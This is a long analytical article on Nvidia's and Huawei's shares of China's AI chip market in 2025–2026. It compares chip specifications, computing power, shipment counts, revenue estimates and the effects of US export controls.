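Jensen Huang gave a third figure for Nvidia's market share on 6 October 2025. At an event held by the trading firm Citadel Securities, he said Nvidia had gone from 95% of the Chinese market to nothing, according to Caixin's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia’s China Market, CEO Says* (2025). *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) quotes him as saying he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea.

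Huang was describing Nvidia's position that day, not its share of the year's sales. SlashGear's *Nvidia's Market Share Plummeted In China* quotes him as saying, "At the moment, we are 100% out of China." He must have meant advanced AI chips, because Nvidia was still selling other products there. In the quarter that included his speech, Nvidia took in $3.0 billion from customers based in China.

Huang's figure of zero was nearly correct for the H20. Nvidia had earned roughly $50 million under its new licences, about 0.1% of its worldwide revenue from data-centre processors in that quarter. But IDC's figures suggest that Nvidia was still shipping more than 150,000 cards a month in China at the time. Huang's figure and IDC's can both be true if Huang meant the powerful chips made for large data centres and IDC included much cheaper ones.

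The 95% figure is from much earlier. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) describes Nvidia's share as falling from 95% to 50% since Joe Biden took office in January 2021. Huang's October comparison therefore covers nearly five years, and by his own account Nvidia had lost almost half of its share before the final drop to zero.

Huang was also describing how Nvidia planned its business. At the same event he said, "In all of our forecasts, we assume zero for China", and called any sales there "a bonus", according to Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*. Nvidia had left the H20 out of its August forecast for the quarter, but said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips if geopolitical problems eased.

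A forecast of zero sales is a cautious assumption, and Nvidia can still make some. In August 2026, Nvidia again assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the coming quarter, then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there.

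## Did equal sales mean equal computing power?

For the same money in 2025, Chinese buyers got roughly five or six times as much calculating speed from Huawei's chips as from Nvidia's H20, and about the same memory speed or slightly less. But Nvidia sold its best chips outside China, and Huawei's total output was about 5% of the computing power Nvidia produced worldwide.

### How to compare AI chips

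A chip's calculating speed is the number of additions and multiplications it can do each second, often given in trillions per second (TFLOPS). The speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number: 16 in the FP16 format, eight in FP8 and four in FP4. Halving the bits makes each number less precise but usually doubles the speed, so a quoted speed means little without its format.

Memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between a chip's memory and its processor, and link bandwidth is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Manufacturers usually list link bandwidth as the total for both directions, so a link listed at 900 GB/s carries 450 GB/s each way.

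US export rules combine speed and number format in a single score, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The table compares the main chips in the same units. The figures for Rubin, Nvidia's current top chip, come from Nvidia. The H200 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, and the H20 figures from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the 910C's speed and memory. Most of the Ascend 950 figures come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by a Huawei executive. The TPP scores are calculated from the speeds.

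| Chip | FP16 (TFLOPS) | FP8 (TFLOPS) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links, both directions (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | not supported | 12,032 | 128 | 3.2 | about 0.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 500 | about 1,000 | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 500 | about 1,000 | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
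| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 140,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 3.0 |

The 950 chips score lower than the older 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire takes this as a possible sign that Huawei's manufacturers are struggling. But the score barely reflects the 950's ability to handle shorter numbers. The 950 can do about 2,000 trillion FP4 operations a second, which will matter more than its FP16 speed to customers whose models work well in FP4.

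The 910C processes eight-bit whole numbers (INT8). *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a 2025 Huawei paper, describes this as comparable in efficiency to FP8.

### Is the H200 six times as powerful as the H20, or thirteen?

TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) says the H200 has 13 times the H20's computing performance, dividing 3,958 TFLOPS by 296. A footnote in a datasheet from Nvidia (2023) explains that the H200's 3,958 is "with sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut for models in which half the numbers are zero in a regular pattern. The chip skips the zeros and works up to twice as fast. The H20's 296 does not include this shortcut, so the ratio of 13 doubles one side of the comparison only. Without sparsity it is:

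1,979 ÷ 296 = 6.7

McGuire puts the ratio at "over six times". Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* gives "almost 6x", perhaps because a chip 6.7 times as powerful is 5.7 times *more* powerful. Bernstein also left sparsity out. A Bernstein report cited in Cao's *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832, which is 1,979 times eight.

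None of these ratios covers memory. The H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times the H20's, so for some work the two chips are much closer in performance than even the lowest published ratio suggests.

A similar problem affects Huawei's claim that its Atlas 350, a card built around the 950PR, is 2.87 times as fast as the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* notes that Huawei was quoting FP4 speed, and the H20 doesn't support FP4. In FP8 the card would be about 2.7 times as fast, so the claim isn't far off. But the card's memory bandwidth is 1.4 TB/s, about a third of the H20's.

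### What Chinese buyers got in 2025

The totals below are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying these specifications by the number of cards each company sold. IDC counted 812,000 Huawei cards. If a third of them were the older 910B, as Epoch AI's production estimates suggest, the average card had about five sixths of the 910C's speed and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H20 revenue implies sales of 370,000 to 525,000 cards. One exaFLOPS is a million TFLOPS.

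| China, 2025 | Huawei Ascends | Nvidia H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 812,000 | 370,000–525,000 |
| FP16 speed | 510 exaFLOPS | 55–78 exaFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.2 million TB/s | 1.5–2.1 million TB/s |

Huawei's chips supplied at least six times as much calculating speed as the H20s, but not much more memory bandwidth. A comparison per dollar is fairer, because H20s made up only part of the $8.2 billion in sales that Bernstein's estimate implies for Nvidia. At $12,000 to $15,000 a card, H20s provided a fifth or a sixth as much FP16 speed per dollar as Huawei's Ascends. Their memory bandwidth per dollar was equal to the Ascends' or up to a quarter higher.

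Including Nvidia's cheaper cards would narrow the gap in speed. Assuming the 1.7 to 1.8 million other Nvidia cards in IDC's count averaged 100 TFLOPS each, they would add about 175 exaFLOPS, but Huawei's total would still be about twice Nvidia's.

Chips also run below their theoretical maximum speed in practice. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, which has the same calculating speed as the H200. Blablová and Rahman take 60% of the H100's theoretical maximum to get 593 TFLOPS for the 910C. But they also cite tests in which H100s reached only 700 to 750 TFLOPS, which would put the 910C at 420 to 450. Even 420 TFLOPS is almost three times the H20's theoretical maximum.

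In 2025, the Nvidia chip on China's legal market was slower than Huawei's 910C because Nvidia had deliberately slowed it down. The H200 and Nvidia's newer chips would have easily beaten the 910C, but Chinese companies could not legally buy them for use in China.

### Why the H20 sold anyway

The H20 is much better at running finished models than its calculating speed suggests. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the parts of the model it needs from memory. This stage is called decode, and for a single user it has a simple speed limit:

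tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

If a model had to read 40 GB from memory for each token, the H20 could produce at most 100 tokens a second, the H200 120, the 910C 80 and the 950PR 40. The H20 would take at least a hundredth of a second to read the data for one token but less than a three-thousandth of a second to do the calculations in FP8, so its processor would be idle nearly all the time.

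Operators avoid this waste by serving many users at once, because one reading of the model can then produce a token for each of them. In this example, the H20's processor would reach its limit at about 37 users and the H200's at about 206. The H20 is therefore competitive when users want fast answers, but less so when the operator wants to serve as many people as possible. The example leaves out that a real chip also has to store and read each user's conversation.

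This explains why Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, found before the H20's launch that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would run language models over 20% faster than the H100. The H20 has about 20% more memory bandwidth than the H100 but less than a sixth of its calculating speed.

The H200 also shows the value of memory. It does no more calculations per second than the H100, but Nvidia claims it runs some models nearly twice as fast. In one of Nvidia's comparisons, the H200 handled 32 requests at once and the H100 only eight, because the H200's larger memory could hold more.

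Training is more demanding because it needs both high calculating speed and high memory bandwidth, and the largest models need tens of thousands of chips working together for a long time. The H20 is a poor choice for training. The 910C is much better on paper, with five times the H20's FP16 speed, but training also depends heavily on software and the links between chips.

Xu said Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill (processing the user's prompt) and recommendation systems. He said the 950DT was designed for decode and training. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's closest Nvidia equivalent is the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with the same FP4 speed and memory bandwidth.

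### Linking weaker chips together

Huawei can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 delivers about 300,000 TFLOPS in 16-bit formats, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200s, the leading system when Huawei launched the CloudMatrix, delivers about 162,000, based on the chip figures in Blablová and Rahman's table. The CloudMatrix is faster because it has more than five times as many chips, although each Ascend chip is only a third as fast as a B200.

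Huawei's lead has since nearly disappeared in FP16. Nvidia's new rack of 72 Rubin chips reaches 288,000 TFLOPS in that format, almost as much as Huawei's 384 chips, and 1.26 million TFLOPS in FP8.

Huawei's answer is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and about eight exaFLOPS in FP8. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia Rubin rack planned for late 2026. That is a fair comparison of single systems, but seven Rubin racks, with only 504 chips in total, would beat the SuperPoD. The version Huawei planned to show in July 2026 was much smaller than the maximum. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) describes a system of 1,024 cards with one exaFLOPS in FP8, slightly less than a single Rubin rack.

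Large clusters are useful only if data moves between the chips quickly enough. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. The same is true of the CloudMatrix's 384 chips, though their full speed is lower. Epoch AI says Huawei cannot do this across 8,192 chips. Huawei will connect 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Data moving between distant chips will share connections that may be congested. Each chip can send 1 TB/s over the network (the advertised 2 TB/s counts both directions), but the network does not guarantee that speed to any particular chip.

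"Mixture of experts" models suit this design. Each is divided into many parts and uses only a few for each token. Spreading the parts across hundreds of chips gives the model more memory, and the messages between chips are small. Epoch AI considers large clusters Huawei's most competitive area, but says there is too little evidence from real use to assume they make up for each chip's weakness.

By September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of the clusters to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says these clusters use the 910C. If all of them had the full 384 chips, the average customer would have about 1,000 chips, which is plenty for running models but far too few for training a leading one. Some customers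 presumably have many more, but no single developer could use all the computing power Huawei sold.

### CUDA and CANN

Most developers write AI programs in a general framework such as PyTorch. Another layer of software translates each operation into instructions for the chip. Nvidia's version is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN. CANN includes a library of ready-made operations, a compiler that arranges them efficiently, and software that manages communication between chips. When the library lacks an operation that a new model needs, or has only a slow version, an engineer has to write a new one.

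Software can affect performance as much as the chip does. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Nvidia's CUDA software is about twelve years older than Huawei's CANN, so its users have had much longer to find and fix the causes of slow performance.

Developers often describe CANN as unstable and badly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them adapt their programs. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend chips, describes Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, as separate software that replaces large parts of the original and has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips.

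Huawei is trying to catch up by opening CANN to outsiders. Xu promised to publish most of its code by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI says Huawei has released many of the components. The 950 also supports a programming style closer to CUDA's. But the developer community is still small, with 5,270 monthly active developers according to AsiaOne.

DeepSeek's experience shows the difference between running and training models on Ascends. When the company tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips and later trained V4 on them too, but ran V4 on Huawei's 950PR. V4 is good evidence that a skilled team can run a leading model on Ascends, but it gives little indication of whether the 950DT, Huawei's training chip, will do better than its predecessors.

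Other Chinese developers divide the work similarly. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips for running models and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. Of the 130 Chinese language models in their data, released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Most of those models predate the 910C, but Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports the same pattern in July 2026. Domestic companies can therefore win most of China's chip sales while the country's most advanced models still depend on Nvidia.

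### Huawei against Nvidia's worldwide output

The best-known estimates of computing power compare Huawei with everything Nvidia makes, whereas Bernstein compares the two companies' sales inside China. McGuire multiplied each company's output by the TPP of its chips. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025, of which 80% were from its newer Blackwell generation. For Huawei he used two cases:

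| Huawei's 2025 output | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|
| 400,000 910Cs ("median") | under 3% |
| 800,000 910Cs ("aggressive") | about 5% |

McGuire considered 800,000 chips a very generous estimate, but later counts by Epoch AI and IDC were about the same. Some of those chips were 910Bs, which are half as fast as 910Cs. Accounting for their lower speed reduces the 5% to just over 4%.

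McGuire was arguing against selling the H200 to China, and a low figure for Huawei helped that argument. But he also used advertised speeds, which probably make Huawei's chips look better than they are, and his high estimate of Huawei's output has held up well.

If 800,000 910Cs equalled 5% of the computing power Nvidia produced worldwide, then by the same calculation the H20s it sold in China in 2025 came to only about half of 1%. Huawei could therefore match Nvidia's sales in China while producing a small fraction of Nvidia's worldwide computing power.

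Epoch AI reaches a similar result for 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, which gives Huawei less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power, or at most 6% at the upper end of its uncertainty range. Like McGuire, Epoch uses theoretical speeds and doesn't account for software or the links between chips.

Epoch also expects each Huawei chip to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028 if Huawei keeps to its plans, should be its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Nvidia also has access to TSMC's manufacturing, which fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's.

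Xu's 2025 schedule had Huawei's Ascend 960 arriving in the fourth quarter of 2027, but AsiaOne reports that the first version, the 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of that year. If it is twice as fast as the 950, as Xu promised, Rubin's FP8 advantage will fall from 17.5 times to about nine. The 960DT would still only match the FP8 speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

### Smuggled and rented chips

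Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that are not counted in its official sales to China. Even a modest number of smuggled chips matters because they are much faster than the H20. About 80,000 H100s would match the combined calculating speed of all the H20s Nvidia sold in China in 2025.

Estimates of the number vary widely. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman thought it was probably in the tens of thousands. Nanos and colleagues later estimated how much electrical power these chips use, which implies there are roughly 750,000 to one million of them. If each were only as fast as an H100, together they would provide between 740 and 990 exaFLOPS, more than all the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2025. But they arrived over several years, and the Ascend figure covers only one.

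Chinese companies also rent computing power in data centres abroad. McGuire found no evidence of a large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. Nvidia's accounts suggest that some may have existed, because customers based in China bought billions of dollars of equipment other than H20s in the first half of 2025.

Bernstein's estimate probably excludes both smuggled and rented chips, though no public account of it confirms this. The estimate leaves $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion for Nvidia chips other than the H20, which would buy only 60,000 to 90,000 smuggled chips at $30,000 each. Bernstein is even less likely to have counted rented chips, since the customer pays for a cloud service and the chips stay in another country.

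Including these sources would raise Nvidia's share of the computing power available to Chinese developers, especially for training. Huawei's lead over the H20 in calculating speed therefore applies only to legal sales within China, and Nvidia may still have supplied more of the computing power that Chinese developers used.

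## Is the 8% forecast for 2026 coming true?

Bernstein's 8% forecast is close to right as a share of spending, if only Nvidia's licensed data-centre chips are counted. They will probably account for about a tenth of what Chinese buyers spend on AI chips in 2026. The forecast is far too low as a share of cards shipped, since Nvidia still led the market in the first half of the year with 34% of shipments.

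The forecast implies Nvidia sales of about $1.9 billion in a market of about $24 billion. Nvidia could reach that by selling 64,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, or 640,000 cards at $3,000 each.

### Cards shipped

IDC counted about 2 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them and Huawei 572,000, or 28% of the total, according to TechNode. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that shipments of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia and AMD make, fell 26% to 991,000. Shipments of other accelerators, including Huawei's, rose almost 80% to 1.016 million, exceeding those of GPUs for the first time.

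The half-year figures in the 2025 columns are calculated from these growth rates, assuming that IDC counted the same products in both years.

| Shipments in China | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 1.9 million | 2.1 million | 2.0 million |
| Nvidia | 1.2 million (64%) | 1.0 million (47%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | just over 300,000 (16%) | about 500,000 (24%) | 572,000 (28%) |

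Nvidia's share fell by about 17 percentage points and then by another 13. A third fall of that size would still leave Nvidia with about 20% of shipments in the second half of 2026.

Even if Nvidia had shipped nothing after June, it would have missed 8% by a long way. Pan and Chen put the 2025 total at about 4 million cards, and Radar Digital attributes to IDC a forecast of 19% growth for 2026:

678,000 ÷ (4.0 million × 1.19) = 14%

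AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives the same growth forecast, but both sites were summarising a Reuters story, so they do not confirm each other. At least one detail in Radar Digital's account also looks wrong. It gives Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon 95% of the non-GPU accelerators, while their market shares in TechNode's account add up to only about 87%.

The exact growth rate hardly matters, though, because 678,000 cards would be 8% of 2026 shipments only if Chinese buyers bought 8.5 million accelerators that year, more than twice as many as in 2025.

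IDC apparently expects Nvidia to finish far above the 14% minimum. It reportedly forecasts that GPU shipments will fall by only 9% over the whole year, which would require a strong second half. If Nvidia kept its 68% of GPU shipments, it would end 2026 with about a third of all accelerators. That estimate may be too high, because Downing (2026) reported in November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that the Nvidia cards China could legally import were running short.

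Very few of the 678,000 cards can have been H200s, since Nvidia had sold none to Chinese companies by mid-May. A Financial Times report from October suggests the others were gaming and workstation cards. Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million of these from Nvidia's range to make up for a shortage of AI computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. The period of these purchases may not match IDC's six months, but they are the best evidence so far that cheap cards account for much of IDC's Nvidia figure.

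### Nvidia's revenue

In May 2026 Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. He has also complained that US policy forced the company to hand Huawei a $50 billion market, according to 凤凰网. His May remark fairly described Nvidia's data-centre business in China at the time, but sales picked up in the summer. By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

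Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed chip sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. That one quarter exceeded the $1.9 billion Bernstein's forecast implied for the whole year. If every other supplier sold exactly what Bernstein expected, Nvidia's share would be:

$2.4 billion ÷ ($22.1 billion + $2.4 billion) = 9.8%

Nvidia may also have sold some H200s to China in the previous quarter. Southern Metropolis Daily's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026) ("Huawei's AI chip shipments in China close in on Nvidia's") reports that Nvidia executives said H200 sales to China were less than 1% of data-centre revenue. They cannot have meant the October quarter, when those sales were $2.4 billion, or 2.2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. If they meant the quarter to July, the sales came to less than $1 billion, because the whole company's revenue was $96.2 billion. Adding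 the full $1 billion would raise Nvidia's share to about 13%.

Nvidia will probably sell few AI chips in China in the last two months of 2026, because it has stopped shipping the H200. Its forecast of $130 billion in worldwide revenue for the current quarter includes nothing from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

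Market growth could bring Nvidia's share back down towards 8%. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that China's production of AI chips doubled in 2026. Bernstein's later estimate for 2025 implies that Chinese suppliers sold $11.8 billion of chips that year. If those sales also doubled, to $23.6 billion, Nvidia's $2.4 billion would be 8% to 9% of the market, depending on how much AMD sold.

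Bernstein's forecast has held up well for these chips, but partly by luck. If Washington had not later allowed the H200, Nvidia's licensed sales for 2026 would have been close to zero and the forecast too high.

It would also be too high if chips in storage didn't count. Most of the licensed H200s had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Nvidia includes Hong Kong in its China revenue, so some of the $2.4 billion may be for chips that no one in mainland China had used. The 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August would be worth about $600 million, or 3% of the market.

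Counting Nvidia's cheaper cards, by contrast, raises its share. The table adds a million of them at assumed prices of $1,500 to $3,000 each. All the revenue shares are calculated using Bernstein's implied sales for the other suppliers.

| What counts | Nvidia's share in 2026 | The 8% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cards shipped, January to June | 34% | Far too low |
| Cards shipped, full year, with none after June | 14% | Too low |
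| Revenue from licensed chips, quarter to October | 10% | Nearly right |
| Revenue from H200s ByteDance and Tencent had by August | 3% | Too high |
| Revenue from licensed chips and a million cheaper cards | 15–20% | Too low |

Bernstein's forecast most likely covered something close to the third row, since its July 2025 model left out gaming cards. Counting smuggled chips would change the result much more. SemiAnalysis's estimate of at least $11 billion of AI servers arriving through Southeast Asia in 2026 would put Nvidia's share well above 30% if most of that money was spent on Nvidia chips.

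### Has Huawei overtaken Nvidia?

Several news sites reported in early October that Huawei had passed Nvidia in China. The claim comes from Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, answering journalists' questions at the company's annual conference on 17 September 2026. A reporter had asked him for Huawei's market share, but he gave no figures.

In *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), a transcript on the Chinese chip news site 芯智讯, Xu replied that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, but that Ascend had passed it according to the data Huawei had collected. Southern Metropolis Daily has a more cautious version, in which he said that Ascend "should" already have passed Nvidia. The newspaper's wording may be closer to what he said, because the transcript contains a stray English word and reads like a translation back into Chinese.

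ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report, describes Huawei as ahead in sales and traces the claim to The Register and a Huawei press release. Xu did not specify whether he meant revenue or units, or over what period.

He was almost certainly right by revenue. Huawei's reported sales imply a price of $8,000 to $10,000 a card, so its 572,000 cards would have brought in $4.6 billion to $5.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's cards would have had to average at least $6,700 to match that, but their implied average in 2025 was about $3,700, even with several hundred thousand H20s included.

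Huawei was still 106,000 cards behind at the end of June. It could have moved ahead over the summer, when its new chips were reaching customers, but IDC has published no count for those months. Huawei also benefits from the claim, and Xu admitted that its data on Nvidia were incomplete.

Bernstein's forecast of a 50% share for Huawei is harder to judge than its 8% forecast for Nvidia. To reach 50%, Huawei would need about $12 billion in revenue for the year, including $6.3 billion to $7.4 billion in the second half, which is 10% to 60% more than in the first. Huawei's plan to ship about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 would be enough, because it leaves about 930,000 for the second half.

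Xu's other answers give some reason for doubt. He said that supplies of the 950PR were still limited and that large-scale deliveries of systems using the more expensive 950DT would not begin until the end of 2026 or early 2027. A delay of a few weeks could push a lot of revenue into 2027. He also expected the worldwide shortage to last until about 2029, and perhaps longer in China, whereas Bernstein expects Chinese output to catch up with demand in 2028.

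Huawei will not reach 50% of the market by units. If it shipped 1.5 million cards, it would have just under a third of the 4.76 million implied by IDC's growth forecast.

### Cambricon, AMD and the smaller suppliers

Nine of the 11 Chinese chip companies IDC tracks shipped more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Cambricon had 5% of shipments, or about 100,000 cards, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Bernstein's forecast implied that Cambricon's sales would rise from about $0.8 billion in 2025 to $2.2 billion in 2026. At the $7,000 a card implied for 2025, its first-half sales were about $0.7 billion, so it would have to sell about twice as much in the second half to match the forecast. A higher price per card, or a shift to more powerful chips, would make this easier.

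Alibaba's T-Head shipped 133,000 cards, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. That was more than any Chinese company except Huawei, but almost exactly half of T-Head's total for 2025, so it was shipping at about the same rate as last year. Biren, a smaller designer, increased its revenue by nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million, according to *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026). The percentage is that large mainly because Biren sold so little in 2025. Its revenue was about 1.5% of half a year's sales in a market worth $24 billion a year.

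AMD's predicted 12% share still looks doubtful. Companies other than Nvidia shipped 313,000 GPUs in the first half, and at least 50,000 of those came from Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker. AMD would have needed about 240,000 for 12% of all accelerators, which would have left at most about 23,000 for Biren and the other Chinese GPU designers.

AMD could meet the forecast by revenue with fewer cards. If its MI308 sold for $12,000, about the price of an H20, AMD would need to sell roughly 240,000 a year to reach the $2.9 billion that Bernstein's forecast implied. IDC counted 160,000 AMD cards in all of 2025, so shipments would have to rise by about 50%, provided every card was an MI308 or equally expensive.

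The Chinese companies' combined share also depends on whether it is measured by units or revenue. If AMD kept its 4% of units, the Chinese companies had about 62% of shipments in the first half, up from 41% in 2025. That is consistent with Li's July headline, which put China's domestic share above 50%, but well below Bernstein's forecast of 80%. Their share of revenue could still reach 80%, because Nvidia's cards were mostly cheap.

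### Other forecasts for 2026

Analysts' forecasts for Chinese suppliers in 2026 range from 45% to about 90%, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Forecast | Published | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein: about 80% Chinese | December 2025 | Probably revenue |
| TrendForce: about 50% Chinese | December 2025 | High-end AI chips |
| TrendForce: about 90% Chinese | August 2026 | Supply to China's market |
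| Morgan Stanley: 45% Chinese | October 2026 | Self-sufficiency |
| Hart: about 60% for Huawei alone | September 2026 | Share by the end of 2026, basis unclear |

TrendForce revised its forecast the most. In December 2025, it still expected large imports of the H200 and forecast that Chinese chips would take about half of the high-end market. By August 2026, it had raised that forecast to about 90%, the figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The main change in between was that Beijing had kept nearly all the H200s out.

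If TrendForce's 90% is a share of 2026 revenue, it now looks slightly high. In a $24 billion market, it would leave about $2.4 billion for foreign suppliers, including AMD, and Nvidia alone made that much in a single quarter. However, IDC's 34% does not refute the 90% if TrendForce was still leaving out cheaper cards.

Morgan Stanley's much lower figure comes from an 8 October report summarised by Southern Metropolis Daily. The bank put China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 35% in 2025 and 45% in 2026, rising to 68% in 2027 and 95% in 2030. "Self-sufficiency" probably means Chinese supply as a share of total demand, including unmet demand. Bernstein's figures for output and demand give 43% for 2025 on that basis, although it estimated the Chinese share of actual sales at 58%. Both firms could therefore be right about 2026, with Chinese companies making 80% of sales but meeting less than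 half of demand.

Hart's 60% figure for Huawei is the weakest of these numbers. Huawei would need about $14.7 billion of revenue in a $24.5 billion market to reach it, well above the $12 billion of orders the Financial Times reported. Someone may have confused Huawei's share of the whole market with its share of Chinese suppliers' sales, since $12 billion is close to 60% of what those suppliers are expected to sell in 2026. The figure could also describe Huawei's share in December alone, after a year of rising production.

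The Bloomberg survey of chip budgets is weaker evidence against Bernstein's forecast than it first appears. Fortune (2026) reports that the survey covered 60 executives at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. A few internet companies dominated demand for the H20, so a survey of mostly smaller buyers could easily miss which chipmakers receive most of the spending.

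## What does the estimate show about US export controls?

Bernstein's estimate is weak evidence on whether the US controls have worked, because it fits both the argument that they gave Huawei a market and the argument that they left China short of computing power. The two sides mostly disagree about what the controls were for. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said the AI race was "not simply about market share" when Jensen Huang testified to the committee on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

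### The argument that the controls backfired

Two days earlier, Huang said in a statement to two House committees that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Brookings also thinks the controls have made American companies lose the Chinese market, because Beijing no longer considers them reliable suppliers.

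The argument is that Nvidia would have kept most of its Chinese customers without the controls. Their money now goes to Huawei, which can spend it on developing better chips. Developers adapt their programs to Huawei's software and stay with it even if Washington later lifts the controls. Eventually Huawei becomes strong enough to compete with Nvidia in other countries.

Huang has billions of dollars at stake, as The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) points out. That is a good reason to check each step of the argument against other evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

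### Would Nvidia have kept its customers?

Nvidia still had about two thirds of the market in 2024, when the best chip it could legally sell in China was the deliberately weakened H20. In 2026 Chinese internet companies ordered $35 billion of its workstation cards. Even if some of these orders were inflated, most private buyers would probably have stayed with Nvidia if the US and Chinese governments had let them.

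The US allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 and H200 to China, but this did not bring its customers back because Beijing kept nearly all the chips out. Brookings blames the export controls for this too, arguing that Chinese officials had learned from them not to rely on American supplies.

McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, offered another explanation in December 2025. He called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. He thought it much less likely that Beijing had failed to understand how few chips China could make. Washington has since offered a much better chip and Beijing still turned away most of the shipments, which counts against his explanation.

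Brookings's explanation fits those events better, but so does ordinary protectionism. If Beijing simply wanted to reserve the market for Chinese companies, it might have pushed Nvidia out eventually even without American controls.

### Do the lost sales pay for Huawei's next chips?

Huawei is certainly earning more, but a company that already sells everything it can make gains few extra sales when a competitor leaves.

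China's chip shortage was severe in late 2026. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). So Huawei would probably have sold nearly all its Ascends that year even if the H200 had been freely available.

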